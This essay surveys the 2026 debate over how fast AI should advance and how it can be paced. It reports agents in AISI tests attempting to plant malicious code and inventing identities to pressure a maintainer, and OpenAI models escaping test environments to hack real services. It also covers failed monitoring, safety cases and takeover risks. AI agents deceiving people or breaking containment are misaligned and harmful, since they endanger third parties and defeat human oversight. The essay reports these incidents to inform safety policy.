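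Both said what evidence would matter to them. Besides a shift in favour of attackers or heavy reliance on AI inside the companies, Narayanan named a general assistant reliable enough to send his emails and book his flights. He said he would change his view substantially if someone built one within a year or two. He would also be impressed if an agent learned, almost entirely in a laboratory, a skill such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

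Cotra listed how well AI skills transfer from games and internal work to messy real tasks as one observation that could separate their views, though she didn't name a single decisive result. She hopes the skills transfer poorly. If AI needs billions of data points for each job, harms should appear first in smaller forms, with many chances to correct them.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. More than a billion people use AI, so companies have not neglected their products in the way Cotra feared they might. But the gap between internal and public models at Anthropic and OpenAI is the kind of thing she worried about, and only the companies' staff and a few invited evaluators can see how large it is.

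### Did the warnings of 2026 change anything?

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises to test what the newest models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI identified. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

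The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and some runs wrongly suggested to the agent that the intended route wouldn't work. AISI also can't tell how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

Still, this is close to the kind of warning Narayanan hopes for. A system failed visibly, did no known damage and gave people a chance to prepare for stronger systems. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

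But up to three days passed before anyone noticed what the agents were doing, and AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. That supports the case for slower growth, because even an institute that specialises in testing AI had let its precautions go out of date.

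The unusual conditions don't fully explain the attack. According to AISI, a nearly impossible task may push a model towards breaking rules, but in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

OpenAI had a warning in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing some training, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold and announcing new protocols to keep control of models during training. About a month after that announcement, a research model still gained limited internet access.

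In its safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run and then paused a much wider range of work on its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. So the first warning changed what OpenAI did but didn't prevent another containment failure.

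Anthropic's November training delay didn't follow an incident at the company, but Amodei had already cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his two reasons for wanting slower progress. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

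The delay would slow AI down by only two or three days, on Lifland's estimate. Yet in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a company may lose weeks of its lead while giving everyone else only a few extra days. That is a poor trade unless the company uses the time well. The transferred staff may matter more than the delay, since 100 people who spend a year on safety do 100 person-years of work regardless of when the next model arrives.

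The warnings changed companies' behaviour within weeks, and governments reacted too. Amodei mentions a White House accord that favours giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, and American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But the companies chose how long to pause, and none has yet fallen far behind by pausing, so their conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what they would do if safety required a year's delay.

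### Can safety research keep up?

Safety research might keep pace if AI speeds it up as much as it speeds up everything else. Such a speedup is most likely for problems that people have already identified and can measure, because an agent can try a method, check the score and try again.

AISI had no such score for an agent that invents people to pressure a maintainer, because it hadn't expected the behaviour. A method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one that can recognise when it is being tested. Agents are also still poor at choosing which safety experiments are worth running, as their near-chance scores on *TASTE* showed.

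Suppose agents do scorable work ten times as fast and all other work continues at its old speed. If 90% of the research that makes models more capable is scorable, that research becomes 5.3 times as fast overall. If only half of safety research is scorable, it becomes 1.8 times as fast. These shares are invented, but if the real ones are similar, safety research would speed up a great deal and still fall further behind.

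Cotra described a related dilemma in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about AI companies' safety plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to use AI more and more in their safety work. Having people check all of that work would slow everything down, but leaving some of it unchecked may give the AI the power to take over. Slower growth makes it easier to choose the checks, which may be its clearest benefit.

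### Delays that competition can remove

Some of the delays that now slow AI are physical, like the months that wheat takes to ripen. Others are choices that a company can change if it is falling behind its competitors, such as how carefully to check an agent's work or how long to wait before using a new model for research.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may drive companies to hand most of their software research to agents, leaving people less able to notice accidents or sabotage. If that happened, a forecast of slow growth that assumes human checks at every step would fail when those checks mattered most. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international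 effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

When rival AI companies trust each other only moderately, more transparency between them can keep both racing, according to a game-theory analysis described in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. If one company stops first and hopes its rival will follow, it helps if the rival learns this quickly, because it can respond sooner. But fast news also means each company loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop, so both may keep waiting. Governments could avoid this problem by requiring both to stop at once, provided they could check that both had done so.

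### Dangerous without being good at everything

Slow progress in medicine or law would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because the models involved were already good enough at hacking. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that are more capable than those in the Hugging Face attack, and as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

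He doesn't show how he arrived at those dates or figures, and the agent in AISI's test was not very good at conning people. But the danger he describes doesn't depend on agents getting better at running companies, treating patients or judging research.

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system needn't surpass people at everything to create serious control problems, especially if companies use it widely or connect it to important decisions. They also distinguish severe harm from extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people everywhere would fail to intervene, survive and recover. Uneven capabilities therefore offer more protection against extinction than against a severe disaster that people survive.

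### Handing over control a little at a time

Gradual growth has its own danger, because people may give up control in steps that each seem reasonable. Suppose that every year companies let AI take over a tenth of the important decisions people still make. After ten years, people would make about 35% of the important decisions they make now, and after twenty years about 12%. No single year would look like a crisis, and each company could point out that its competitors were doing the same.

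According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people who hand over decisions lose control only when they no longer have a realistic way to take those decisions back. A hospital that lets an agent manage its medicines is still in control if its pharmacists could do the job tomorrow. If it stopped training pharmacists ten years ago, it may have the legal right to switch off the agent but no safe way to do so.

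Narayanan's comparison with companies' dependence on the internet is a little too comforting, because a company that relies on the internet still uses its own judgement to choose its strategy. But he is right that people would have far more chances to keep their skills and alternatives if the change took decades rather than two years. They would have to pay for that deliberately, since employers would be tempted to save money by cutting a pharmacist who is there only in case the agent fails.

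### Better defences or limits on research?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient by watching how people use AI, strengthening the defences that any attacker would have to get past, and responding as problems appear. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They also think people can control AI without first aligning its goals, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. The containment failures at OpenAI count against that optimism, though neither was a disaster.

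Narayanan's objection to stronger measures is partly political. He told Cotra that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom to prevent speculative harms, and pointed to the backlash against SB 1047, a fairly weak Californian safety bill. The politics have since changed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down.

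Safer software and better screening of dangerous materials would help whether growth is fast or slow, so resilience is worth funding. However, society can't practise defending itself against a model that hasn't been released. If the first serious failure happens inside an AI company, defences built in response to public products may be too weak.

This is why people who share Cotra's worry want limits on research inside the companies. The proposals differ greatly in how much time they would buy:

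| Proposal | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 60-day wait before using a new model for AI research | about 4 months until superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

The first estimate comes from Lifland and the second from Gould and Bostock. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap. In one of its examples, a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to making models more capable from 64% to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. The more AI research depends on computing power, the better such a cap should work. That same dependence is also a reason to doubt that growth will be fast. Larsen and Dean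 still think a year is probably too short, and would use the time to negotiate something more lasting.

Another approach is to let companies continue until an outside auditor rejects their safety case. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. OpenAI's experience in September supports this, since its safety case relied on an assumption about internet access that turned out to be false.

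Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public, so it would be policing itself with so much money at stake. Amodei does ask for laws, including some that would let the government block dangerous training. But he rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay could use up the whole lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would preserve some of the lead, but probably not for many years. Lifland would therefore pause AI research now and try very hard to reach an agreement with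 China. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

The two camps agree most about disclosure. Narayanan said he strongly supported letting outsiders see how companies use AI internally, and called it a much lighter intervention than restricting open models. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how each company divides its computing power. IFP, an American think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, along with laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

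Disclosure may still not settle the argument in time. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, though better indicators would give a much clearer picture. Governments could require the figures now, before they decide whether to cap anything. A cap would need auditors who already know how a company uses its chips, and a fast acceleration wouldn't leave time to train them.
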